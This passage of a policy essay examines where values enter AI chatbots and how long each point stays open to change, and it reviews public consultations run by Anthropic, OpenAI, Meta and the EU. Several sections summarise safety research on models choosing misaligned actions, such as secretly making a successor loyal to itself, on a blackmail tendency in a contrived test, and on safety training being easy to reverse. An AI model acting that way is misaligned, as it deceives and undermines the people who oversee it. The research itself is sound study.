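| Agreements of 2008 | Attorneys general, 2006 | None | No binding duty |
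| FTC order | Canadian commissioner and EPIC, 2009 | 2012 | 3 years |
| NetzDG | German task force, 2015 | 2018 | Over 2 years |
| Digital Services Act | The same task force | 2023 | 8 years |
| Australian age limit | American pediatricians, 2011 | 2025 | Over 14 years |
| Meta settlement | American pediatricians, 2011 | 2026 | 15 years |

The last two figures depend heavily on what counts as a warning. The American Academy of Pediatrics described "Facebook depression" in 2011, but the evidence was thin and other researchers disputed it. If the count starts instead in 2021, when a former employee leaked Facebook's internal research on teenage girls and body image, the delays fall to about four and five years.

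Those who think the law came too late argue that even five years is a long time in a childhood. Meta bought Instagram in 2012 but introduced teen accounts only in 2024 (Broadband Breakfast, *A Reckoning on Social Media Addiction Came Late for Many Kids*, 2026). By then teenagers had spread their time over several apps, so a rule for one company achieved much less than it might have in 2008. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) argue that American governments keep patching old laws instead of writing suitable new ones, and that the problems these patches cause compound.

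But the American laws of the 1990s arrived in plenty of time to settle who is liable for a post and when a child may join, and both norms have lasted for more than a quarter of a century. Early law can therefore settle norms very well, but it may settle the wrong ones. Congress wrote Section 230 for bulletin boards and chose the age of 13 as a compromise over marketing data.

The products were easier to change than either reading suggests. Meta agreed to rebuild its defaults for teenagers within months, once a jury was about to judge it. Most of the delay came from Congress, the courts and Meta's protection under Section 230. In Collingridge's terms, the control cost of a time limit was fairly low all along, and the response time was long because outsiders had few ways to demand a limit.

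Early laws might have aged better if they had included a way to revise them. Congress let the FTC update COPPA's list of personal information but not its age limit. Australia's minimum-age law requires an independent review within two years of taking effect. The reviewers will have evidence that Congress lacked in 1998, but Parliament will still have to act on their findings.

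## Where values enter an AI system and how long each point stays open

Meta could have limited teenagers' time on Instagram within months, years before anyone required it to, but how quickly a company can change a chatbot's behavior depends on where the norm comes from. A rule about teenage dieting, for example, can enter an AI system through its training text, the developer's model specification, post-training, a product's default settings, or the habits of the people and businesses that use it. Developers revisit most of these when they build a new model, so a choice that is too expensive to change in this year's model may be open again in the next.

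### Training text

A developer's data team chooses the text for pretraining, mostly from the web, and decides what to filter out. Outsiders write most of that text but usually can't find out which parts a company used. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, but a summary would not show which texts on a given subject, such as crash diets, a model was trained on. A few research groups, such as the makers of the OLMo models, publish the text itself.

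In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether this text affects how a model behaves as well as what it knows. They pretrained four versions of a small model on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and varied only the text about AI. Two versions got extra documents, about 1 per cent of the total, which showed AI systems behaving well in one version and badly in the other. They then gave each version written dilemmas with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as secretly making a successor model loyal to itself. The extra documents covered the scenarios in only some of these dilemmas.

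| Text about AI in pretraining | Misaligned choices, scenarios in the extra documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

All four versions then had the same post-training. With a standing instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version that had read about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the version trained on ordinary text. But the version with extra bad examples also did better than the ordinary one, so early text does not shape final behaviour in a simple way. The results are also multiple-choice answers from a small model, which may be a poor guide to what a large chatbot tells a real teenager.

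Each training run took about 20,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips, or $40,000 to $60,000 at an assumed price of $2 to $3 an hour. Training the much larger models behind leading chatbots probably costs many millions of dollars. But the researchers got most of the benefit by adding the good documents only in the last tenth of this training, so a developer could act on late advice without starting again. Outsiders would still need the developer's help, because the good documents alone numbered about 7.5 million and were written by other AI models.

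Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that pretraining also makes a model tend to revert after later training has changed it. They fine-tuned pretrained models in three steps and saved a copy after each. They then trained earlier copies to imitate later ones, and vice versa. Training loss, the model's average error on the text it is learning, was lower going backwards in all 27 comparisons. For one model, the loss was 0.167 from the third copy back to the first and 0.235 in the other direction. But some gaps were tiny, the smallest being 0.1719 against 0.1721.

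The researchers also trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe conversations and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with the most safety training lost it fastest. In similar tests, the effect grew with model size and the amount of pretraining text. Ji and colleagues explain this with a theory in which a small disturbance changes how well a model fits each dataset in inverse proportion to the dataset's size. If the pretraining text is 10,000 times as large as the safety data, the fit to the safety data changes about 10,000 times as much as the fit to the pretraining text.

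The evidence that models are pulled back towards their pretraining is suggestive but incomplete. The unsafe conversations taught unsafe behaviour directly, so some of the decline may be new learning rather than a return to pretraining. The models also had at most 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and are now several generations old. Still, the finding matters for businesses that fine-tune a developer's model for their own products. A company that trained a model to be an enthusiastic fitness coach could unintentionally make it less cautious with teenagers.

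### The model specification

A specification is the easiest of the five for outsiders to read and for a company to edit. The company's staff approve the wording, and changing a sentence takes little more than their time.

OpenAI dates each version of its Model Spec. It published the first on 8 May 2024 and a much longer one on 12 February 2025. Four more followed that year, on 11 April, 12 September, 27 October and 18 December. The October version expanded the guidance on mental health, and the December version added the principles for users under 18. OpenAI therefore revised the document five times in about 19 months, with versions six weeks to nine months apart.

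Anthropic has revised its document less often than OpenAI. It published a constitution for Claude in May 2023 and replaced it 32 months later, in January 2026. A gap that long makes each revision matter more, whereas a campaigner who missed one of OpenAI's revisions in late 2025 had another chance within weeks.

Frequent revision also makes gains less secure, but outsiders can at least compare the published versions and object to changes. They need to check the chatbot's answers too, since these may not yet reflect the latest version.

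### Post-training

In post-training, the developer's researchers decide which answers to use as examples and which to reward. Outsiders rarely see these choices and must judge them from the finished model's behaviour. Developers usually repeat post-training for each new model and can also redo it for an existing one.

Post-training often has two main steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, it learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) studied which step settles a model's opinions. The researchers asked four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters 550 questions on 11 subjects, such as immigration and abortion, at many points during training. Another model, GPT-4o, judged how far each answer supported the subject, opposed it or stayed neutral. Two of the researchers checked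 a sample of 100 judgements and agreed with 92 per cent of them.

They measured two things:

- drift magnitude = average probability of a stance at the end of a training step − its probability at the start
- drift time = share of the training needed to come close to the stance's highest or lowest point

Fine-tuning changed the models' opinions quickly, and the direction depended on the examples. WildChat is a set of real conversations with a chatbot that often avoided taking sides, and 72 per cent of the relevant examples were neutral. When the researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on it, neutral answers about immigration rose by 0.38, with nearly all of the increase in the first 9 per cent of training. With Alpaca, a set of artificial examples, neutral answers rose by only 0.01 and supportive ones by 0.15. The makers of both sets mainly wanted to teach models to follow instructions,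 so their influence on the models' opinions was unintentional.

Preference training on two popular datasets changed stances much less. No stance on abortion moved by more than 0.13. The researchers call the changes "minimal", which slightly understates them, because one method raised support for action on climate change by 0.27. They found that the better and worse answers in these datasets usually differed in style rather than opinion. They then built a set of 9,453 questions, each with one answer in favour and one against. Training on this set with a method called DPO strongly increased support for immigration, with a drift magnitude of 0.53. Another method, PPO, left opinions almost unchanged, probably because it penalizes the model for moving far from its fine-tuned version.

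This suggests that a campaign group should ask about the example answers first. If a developer wants preference training to change its model's diet advice, it should compare an answer that gives a calorie target with one that doesn't. Comparing two answers that both give the target, one more politely than the other, would teach the model very little about whether to give it.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team found something similar in much larger models in 2026. It took versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had completed only pretraining, gave them only supervised fine-tuning, and compared them with the versions Google had released. The two groups behaved very similarly on harmful requests, ethical dilemmas, a test of cheating at programming and a sample of 50,000 anonymized user prompts. The team warned that other companies' models, and later versions of Gemini, might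 be different.

There is also evidence that the later steps matter. *RoleConflictBench* (2025) gave models dilemmas about conflicting duties and recorded the values behind their choices. In family dilemmas, the OLMo2 model favoured benevolence 37 per cent of the time after pretraining, 64 per cent after fine-tuning and 83 per cent in its final version. Fine-tuning made the larger difference, so it seems to be the best single point for outside input on a model's opinions, although later training can still change them.

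A trait may be hard to remove even when its source is known. In a follow-up, Google DeepMind studied traits that Gemini had after fine-tuning and other models lacked, including confusion about dates and a tendency to blackmail in a contrived test. It reported that deleting examples of unwanted behaviour from the fine-tuning data often works surprisingly poorly.

### Traits that pass between models

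One possible reason such filtering fails is that training data can carry traits that nobody can see in it. Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, told one model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned another copy of the same original model on those lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12 per cent of the time before this training and more than 60 per cent of the time afterwards. The effect largely disappeared when the two models came from different original models.

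*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) questions how general this effect is. It attributes the effect to LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to a model and leaves the original weights unchanged. If that is right, the effect is less of a concern for developers that retrain whole models. The explanation is hard to check for the GPT models in the original study because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

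*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) studied how a preference for elephants transferred in four small OLMo models. When the researchers replaced the first model's number sequences with resampled ones, only 5 to 36 per cent of the effect remained. An earlier experiment with Pythia models preserved much more of it, though the two experiments also differed in other ways. The transfer appears to be real, but its strength depends heavily on the model and the method.

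Developers use existing models to write examples and rank answers for new ones, so a new model might pick up values that reviewers can't see in its training data. A group of parents could read every training example about food, find nothing wrong, and still get a chatbot with an unhealthy attitude to dieting. They would have to test the model as well as read the data.

### Product defaults

Product teams set the defaults for the company's own chatbot, and business customers set them for products they build on the same model. Outsiders can read the parts of these settings that companies choose to publish. The settings are the quickest to change, because a new standing instruction takes effect without retraining. Anthropic's instruction on song lyrics appeared within days of news of a lawsuit.

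An instruction of this kind is easy to add, but it covers only the developer's own product. To reach a diet app built on the same model, the developer would have to put the norm into the model itself or require its business customers to adopt it. Developers also let businesses keep using older models for a while, so a norm in the newest model may still take months to reach every app.

### Habits of users and business customers

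Habits form without anyone deciding on them or setting a date to revise them. Outsiders can see some of how people use chatbots through surveys and public apps, but the companies hold most of the data. As a rough illustration, suppose that 1,000 apps rely on an AI model to give calorie targets by default, and that each would need 80 hours of work to do without them. The model's developer might change the default in an hour, but the app makers would together need 80,000 hours, or more than 40 working years, to adapt.

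Users' habits may also affect the next model. A teenager who is used to instant diet plans may rate them highly, and the developer may train on those ratings. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, put this loop into a mathematical model in which a group of people and one AI try to estimate an unknown quantity. The AI gives each person's belief a weight, λ1, and each person gives the AI's answer a weight, λ2. People don't realize that the answer already includes their own opinion, so they count it twice. If N is the number of people plus the AI, the outcome depends on:

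(N − 1) × λ1 × λ2

When this figure is above 1, the loop strengthens itself and the group becomes confident in a false answer. At 1 or below, the group eventually finds the true one. With 100 people, raising both weights from 0.05 to 0.2 raises the figure from 0.25 to 4, which is enough to make the group confident in a false answer.

The formula is too simple to apply directly to a real chatbot. With 1.2 billion users, it would predict lock-in even if both weights were as low as 0.00003. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows, and that fact-checking also works against the loop.

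In one simulation, 100 people repeatedly consulted an AI authority that had read all their opinions. Their opinions on the legacy of the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg began in two camps and had almost completely converged after 200 rounds. But the same small model, GPT-4.1-Nano, simulated both the people and the authority, so this is weak evidence about real people.

WildChat's records of real conversations are better evidence. The variety of ideas in users' messages fell suddenly after the release of some new GPT versions and stayed lower. In other cases it rose over time, perhaps because people were finding new uses for the models. The timing of the falls fits the theory, though a new version may also attract different users or tasks.

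### The five points compared

The table puts Collingridge's two measures next to what outsiders can see. The last two columns give rough estimates, based on the evidence above, of what it would cost a large developer to change one norm, such as the rule on diet plans for teenagers, and how long it would take most users to notice.

| Point of entry | Who decides | What outsiders can see | How often it changes | Control cost (estimate) | Response time (estimate) |
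|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | Developer's data team | Usually a summary at most | With each newly pretrained model | Very high for a full run, much lower for late additions | 6 months to over a year |
| Model specification | Company staff | The published text | Every 6 weeks to 9 months at OpenAI, after 32 months at Anthropic | Very low | Weeks to revise, then up to 3 months or more to affect answers |
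| Post-training | Developer's researchers | The model's answers, rarely the data | With most new models, every few months | Moderate | Weeks to months |
| Product defaults | Product teams and business customers | The parts companies publish | At any time | Very low for each product | Hours to weeks |
| Habits | Users and app makers | Surveys, public apps and some research data | Continuously | High, and spread over many people | Months to years |

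The changes that are easiest to make are also the easiest to undo or avoid. A campaign could begin by seeking a product default, which might protect teenagers within days, and then press for the same rule in the specification and the fine-tuning examples for the next model.

A developer can reconsider these choices with each new model, but it may instead reuse the old examples, have the old model write new ones, and keep the answers its customers expect. A norm can then last through several generations of models without anyone choosing it again.

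### Weights that anyone can download

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own computers without contacting the developer. The developer cannot update that copy, switch it off or see how people use it. Deleting the original file doesn't affect existing copies, and anyone who has one can pass it on. A court might order known businesses to stop using the model, but it couldn't find every copy. The developer can offer a safer version, but each user decides whether to switch.

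Users of open models can also fine-tune their copies and remove norms that outsiders worked to have included. Ji and colleagues warn that if safety training becomes easy enough to reverse, misusing open models will take much less effort. Outsiders who want a norm built into the weights therefore need to persuade the developer before release.

Open release also gives outsiders a kind of influence they lack over closed models. A clinic could fine-tune its own copy to ask about eating disorders before it discusses food, without the developer's permission. Researchers can study the model's inner workings and find faults sooner. They can then correct those faults in their own copies, but not in everyone else's.

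### Models that only the company uses

Companies also use new models internally before the public sees them, partly to help build later ones. Until then, users can't complain about a model's answers and journalists can't test it. If the model writes training examples or ranks answers for its successor, it could affect the successor's values before outsiders know the earlier model exists.

The best public evidence on this kind of use comes from METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic invited METR to examine about 11 weeks of internal data, from mid-August to late October 2026. METR takes no payment for its work, although AI companies give it access to their models.

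METR estimated that Anthropic was recently improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

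If progress were twice as fast as before, a model that staff use for three months before release would be ahead of the public one by six months of progress at the old pace. People who see only released models may also misjudge the speed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone fit a pattern of steady progress with one sudden jump. The data on internal models make that reading much harder to defend.

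METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the published version, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to share its main conclusions and to say where the removals mattered. Outsiders usually learn much less than this, but they must still take a large part of the argument on trust, and METR was involved only because Anthropic had invited it.

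Access did allow METR to disagree with Anthropic, which in August had published a report on the risks of automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but says they may already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. METR published the review in November, nearly four months after the date it assessed. An outside check this slow can correct the record, but it comes too late to affect how the company uses a model in its first weeks.

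On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff to areas including alignment. Amodei said the delay was meant to improve security and alignment and was not a response to an incident. He called six weeks a substantial delay because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

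The delay gives more time to choose the training text, which is the most expensive choice to change later. Clinicians could use that time to suggest material on eating disorders, but only if Anthropic asked for it or agreed to consider it. The delay does not affect the models people already use, so a dieting teenager would see no difference this winter.

Anthropic is also introducing a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve later ones, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026). Two weeks is too short for an investigation like METR's, but if Anthropic gave an outside group access to the model, the group could run tests it had already prepared, such as a set of questions written in the voices of fictional teenagers.

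## Public consultations on how AI should behave

AI developers have sometimes asked outsiders for advice without being pressed to. Since 2023, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have each consulted members of the public about how chatbots should behave, usually about a thousand at a time. None promised to follow the results. The European Union consulted a similar number of people and organizations on its code of practice for AI models, which is backed by a law.

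### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public input into technology, asked 1,002 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot (Huang, Liao and colleagues, *Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024). The sample was representative by age, gender, income and region, but the researchers admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and talked about it with friends or family.

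Participants used Polis, an online tool in which people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own for others to vote on. They did not debate one another. The researchers supplied 21 initial statements, and participants contributed 1,127 and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense and requests that could not be met through training, which left 275 statements.

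A program sorted the participants by their votes into two opinion groups, one nearly twice as large as the other. The researchers scored each statement as follows:

group-aware consensus = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

The cutoff was 0.723. Suppose that 90 per cent of the larger group and 80 per cent of the smaller one agree with a statement. It scores 0.72 and is excluded, although about 86.5 per cent of all participants support it. A statement with 86 per cent support in both groups scores 0.74 and is included. The score penalizes statements that one group dislikes, so *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) is only partly right to describe the process as a kind of majority rule. But the score protects only groups that can be identified from voting patterns, so parents of teenagers with eating disorders, scattered across both groups, would get no special protection.

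The researchers turned the surviving statements into 75 principles. They trained one model on these and another on the 58 principles Anthropic was then using for Claude, and kept everything else the same. The two lists shared about half their ideas. The public list put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people, and it more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid.

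| Measure | Public principles | Anthropic's principles |
|---|---|---|
| Language and knowledge test | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School maths test | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, rated by people | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness, rated by people | 0 | 22 |
| Social bias, nine categories | Lower in all nine | Higher in all nine |

The human ratings work like chess ratings, and a gap of 22 points means people would prefer the answer from Anthropic's version only about 53 per cent of the time. The lower bias is the most encouraging result, but the researchers trained only one model on each list, and a second run might have given somewhat different scores.

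Some answers improved. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the publicly sourced model explained why it was real, while the other model declined to give a view. Other answers got worse. The public list favoured responses that show "learning from mistakes", and the model trained on it misleadingly claimed to be learning all the time.

The public list was also weaker on points relevant to the dieting fifteen-year-old. Anthropic's principles included not offering medical advice and preferring answers that would be unobjectionable if shared with children. The public list had no close match for either, though it included a preference for answers that promote good mental health. One of the researchers' starting statements was that AI should not act as if it were giving official medical advice, but that statement did not reach the final list. All the participants were adults, and the instructions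 called for general rules, not rules for teenagers.

### From a public statement to a trained behaviour

Three of the statements concerned disability. One asked for AI that was adaptable, accessible and flexible for people with disabilities, another for accessibility, and the third for understanding. The researchers merged them so that one idea would not count three times, and reworded the result as an instruction to choose the response that best fits all these qualities.

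During training, the model wrote pairs of answers, and an AI judge picked the answer in each pair that better fitted a principle. Further training rewarded answers like the ones the judge picked. In Anthropic's original method, the judge uses one randomly drawn principle for each comparison, so it would have applied the disability principle in about one comparison in 75.

The participants' wish could have been lost at any of these steps. A disabled person who had not followed the news about chatbots could not take part. The researchers might have judged the wish impossible to train, as they did with a statement that AI should report illegal activity. Slightly less support in one opinion group could have put it below the cutoff. The training prompts were also a weakness, because the researchers gave both models the same set of harmful requests. Probably few of these concerned accessibility,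 so the two answers may seldom have differed on it.

The trained model showed a comparatively large drop in bias about disability. But the participants had asked for accessibility, and the test measured whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question leaves out information. A model could pass and still give a blind user instructions that depend on a picture. *C3AI* (2025) notes that researchers had not yet investigated how well a model trained this way follows any particular principle. Its own experiments found that models followed principles about what to avoid better than principles about what to do. This suggests that models may have trouble following the public's list, which consists mostly of principles about what to do.

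At least one principle from this research moved from the research model to a product. In March 2024 Anthropic announced that it had added the principle, which concerns disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. The company mentioned no other principles from the public list in the announcement. In January 2026 it replaced its list of principles with a long document that explains its reasoning, so the addition lasted less than two years in that form.

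### OpenAI's grants

In May 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit arm offered ten grants of $100,000 to teams that would each test a democratic way of setting rules for AI with at least 500 participants. One suggested question was when, if ever, a chatbot should give medical advice. According to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), the answers mattered less than finding better methods, and the results were not "intended to be binding", at least for now.

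OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that nearly 1,000 teams applied and ten won grants. Many of the ten found that public opinion changed frequently, even from day to day, and some found that people recruited online were unusually optimistic about AI. One team produced guidelines, including some on vaccine information, that were supported by more than 72 per cent of each group of Democrats, Republicans and independents. But each of its sessions included a few people who thought it wrong to stop a chatbot answering certain questions, whatever the reason, and they were outvoted.

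A different team questioned 500 Americans about three divisive requests, one of them for advice about abortion. *What are human values* (2024) reports that 89.1 per cent felt well represented. Values from people with direct experience, such as women who had sought advice about an abortion, often ranked highest, even though nobody had identified these people as experts. A similar process could be a good way to hear from people who have recovered from eating disorders. However, participants' satisfaction is weak evidence that a company will use what they say.

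OpenAI promised to set up a team to build public input into its models. By February 2025, pilot studies with about 1,000 people had informed some changes to its rules, according to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025).

### What OpenAI adopted and refused in 2025

A later study, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), involved about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. All could read English. Each looked at 5 to 20 requests that OpenAI had selected, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking. They did not read the Model Spec.

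OpenAI told a version of GPT-5 to rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80 per cent of the time. This agreement may partly reflect the model's training to give answers people like, rather than public support for the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that the model had already learned from data on human preferences, which probably affected how it applied the rules.

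Researchers and AI systems then looked for changes to the Model Spec that would reduce the disagreements, and OpenAI's staff decided which to accept. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) and OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) describe one adopted change and two that OpenAI turned down or put off:

| Proposal | Decision | OpenAI's reason |
|---|---|---|
| State that political content for a broad audience is allowed whatever the topic, party or politician | Adopted | It clarified an existing rule |
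| Allow more political content tailored to particular people | Not adopted | Risk of political targeting on a large scale |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | Needed more research and safeguards |

OpenAI accepted a clearer statement of what it already allowed and held back the two changes that would have most affected its models' answers. Its reasons were respectable, since participants had compared answers without having to weigh one principle against another, such as freedom to request erotica against children's safety. But OpenAI could have explained these concerns to the same people and asked them again. It did not do so, and it did not check its final proposals with them.

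OpenAI also says it is less likely to adopt public proposals about its higher-level rules. These rules appear to include its safeguards for users under 18, so a proposal about teenage dieting would probably face a harder review than one about tone.

In January 2026 OpenAI's researchers released the reasons behind the rankings as a public dataset. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) collected about 15,000 criteria for good answers to 986 requests, then condensed them to about four per request. In a follow-up, 982 people preferred the answer that scored higher on these criteria a little over 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

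The condensed version can hide disagreement. One invented user, a manager, asked how to avoid hiring women without being sued. Participants wanted the model to state a clear moral objection, and also to stay neutral and non-judgmental. Neither request appears in the condensed list, under which the model should warn about the law and challenge the stereotype. A company that trained on this list would have to decide on the moral tone itself. The dataset does not commit OpenAI to anything, and Hitzig and colleagues stress that the criteria represent the participants' opinions, not the company's.

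### Meta's forums

In October 2023 Meta held a forum with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2024). The forum used deliberative polling, which surveys people before and after they discuss a subject in small groups, so that organizers can see which opinions people keep after discussion. Majorities in each country found it acceptable for chatbots to seem human and to use past conversations, as long as users knew.

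A year later Meta consulted 887 people in India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa about AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* reports broad support for personalized AI. But one of the two main questions was how agents should provide "proactive, personalized experiences", which assumes that they should. Under Schot's tests for constructive technology assessment, this lets people adapt a plan but not question it.

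Jennifer Broxmeyer, a governance director at Meta, said the company published the results so that other companies, researchers and governments could use them (Broxmeyer, 2024, *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*). Neither forum was binding, and it is hard to trace any particular rule for Meta's chatbots to the participants' recommendations.

### The constitution of January 2026

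Anthropic did not repeat its public experiment when it rewrote Claude's constitution. The new document's title page lists Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith as lead authors and several Claude models among the contributors. Willison counted fifteen outside reviewers, two of them Catholic clergy. Such reviewers can greatly improve a document's reasoning, but Anthropic chose them and was free to ignore them.

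The new format may partly explain the change of method. Researchers can compile a list of one-sentence principles from votes, but they can't easily produce a long chain of explanations that way. People could still comment on a draft, or judge how Claude should handle particular cases, such as a teenager who asks for a diet plan.

Anthropic had recently shown that it could reach far more than a thousand people. Landemore recounts that in 2025 an AI interviewer questioned nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries in a single week. The interviews covered how people used AI and what they hoped to use it for, but did not ask them to choose its rules.

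### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them and respect copyright, and requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks. The code of practice explains how companies can comply. Nearly 1,000 participants, including developers, academics, rights holders and campaign groups, joined the opening meeting on 30 September 2024, and an initial consultation drew about 430 submissions. Thirteen independent experts led four working groups and published three drafts for comment before the final text appeared on 10 July 2025, more than two months late.

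Campaign groups complained that the developers had better access to the drafters. The drafters held separate workshops with the companies whose models the code would cover, while most other participants relied on written comments and crowded online meetings, and had two weeks to respond to the first draft. In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which monitor corporate lobbying, argued that this arrangement had helped the companies weaken the code. Reporters Without Borders had withdrawn the month before, saying the code did too little to protect reliable news and information.

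The third draft had made it optional for companies to assess several risks, including large-scale discrimination. Under the final code, signatories with the most powerful models must always assess four risks: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, loss of human control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. They must also consider whether their models create other serious risks, including to fundamental rights. This partly addresses the campaigners' complaint, but leaves more to each company's judgement.

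Separate meetings with developers were partly defensible, because the drafters needed to know what was technically possible. The code was also voluntary, so companies could refuse to sign a version they disliked. Meta refused, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it. Companies that don't sign must still obey the act and show that they comply in another way. None of the company consultations was backed by a similar legal duty. But the code covers fewer subjects than those consultations, and most questions about how a chatbot should talk to a dieting teenager fall outside it.

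| Exercise | Who took part | Stage | What changed | Was the developer bound? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | 1,002 American adults | Training of a research model | One principle added to Claude's constitution | No |
| OpenAI's grants, 2023 | Ten teams, with at least 500 participants required for each | Before OpenAI had published a Model Spec | New methods and a team at OpenAI | No |
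| Collective alignment, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Revision of existing rules | Some clarifications | No |
| Meta's forums, 2023 and 2024 | 1,545 and 887 people | General principles for existing and planned products | No clearly traceable rule | No |
| Claude's constitution, 2026 | Fifteen outside reviewers | Review before publication | Not clear from the published text | No |
| EU code of practice, 2024–25 | Nearly 1,000 participants | Three public drafts | A code that most leading Western developers signed | By the AI Act, whether or not it signed |

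### Legitimacy without power

Critics say these exercises make companies' rules look democratic while the companies keep all the power. Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us*, argues that a few private firms are in effect writing a new constitution for American life without citizens' input. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, observes that Claude's constitution explicitly makes Anthropic the one who decides. The article adds that a very thorough document can make open questions look settled.

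OpenAI takes nearly the opposite view of thorough documents, arguing that a detailed public text helps people tell whether a model's behaviour is a mistake or a deliberate choice. It also says that it has made many changes in response to public feedback (OpenAI's account of its approach). This seems right, but people can criticize a text without having any say in its next version.

The developers have other replies. In 2023 OpenAI listed "participation washing" among the dangers grant applicants should guard against, and described its own efforts as a complement to regulation and not a substitute. A Meta representative told Democracy Technologies that "the commitment is very real". Gardels is encouraged by Tino Cuéllar, Anthropic's new head of global affairs, who has said that democracies must set the terms on which AI advances.

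These exercises could also be first steps. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) treats Meta's forums and Anthropic's experiment as signs of a promising direction. That reading was fair in 2024 but has become harder to defend. Anthropic's next constitution involved fewer outsiders than its experiment had, and OpenAI was still calling its work an early-stage experiment more than two years after it announced the grants.

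A good test of shared power is whether a public request has ever led a developer to adopt a rule it did not want. None of these consultations offers a clear example. The disability principle required Anthropic to give up little, and OpenAI's change on political content clarified an existing rule. The vote that Facebook honoured in 2009 was similar, since users approved what the company had proposed. The charge is therefore largely correct about power, but the consultations did improve some wording and put at least one public idea into a model that people used.

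The criticism is more serious because Anthropic's experiment told participants that they would "play a part in the decision-making processes at a leading AI lab". Huang and colleagues were careful afterwards not to claim that the results represented the will of the American public. A promise, made before the vote, to publish an answer to every recommendation would have given participants a clearer idea of their part.

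Another criticism is that consultations can leave out established groups. *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that AI companies define democracy as random selection plus reasoned discussion. A random sample is usually fairer than a self-selected crowd, but its members disperse when the consultation ends. Established groups are best placed to follow up. A patients' association, for example, can return the next year, compare the new model with what the company promised and complain to a newspaper.

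### Landemore's three tiers

Landemore, who advised OpenAI on its grants, thinks the companies have proved that consultation can work and now lack the will to use it. She proposes three tiers of public deliberation, each slower and more thorough than the last.

In the first, the big AI companies would use their own chatbots to ask people around the world what AI should do and never do. Within months this could produce an interim draft that keeps regional differences visible. In the second, people would discuss the draft with one another online, with AI systems as moderators. Gardels compares this to Engaged California, a state-run platform on which Californians are discussing AI's effects on work and society. In the third, local and national citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible, would feed into a global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the earlier text.

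The order is meant to deal with uncertainty about how quickly AI will advance. If it advances very quickly, the world has at least a rough public statement, and if there is more time, slower deliberation can correct the statement. This is similar to Collingridge's advice to act in ways that people can later reverse.

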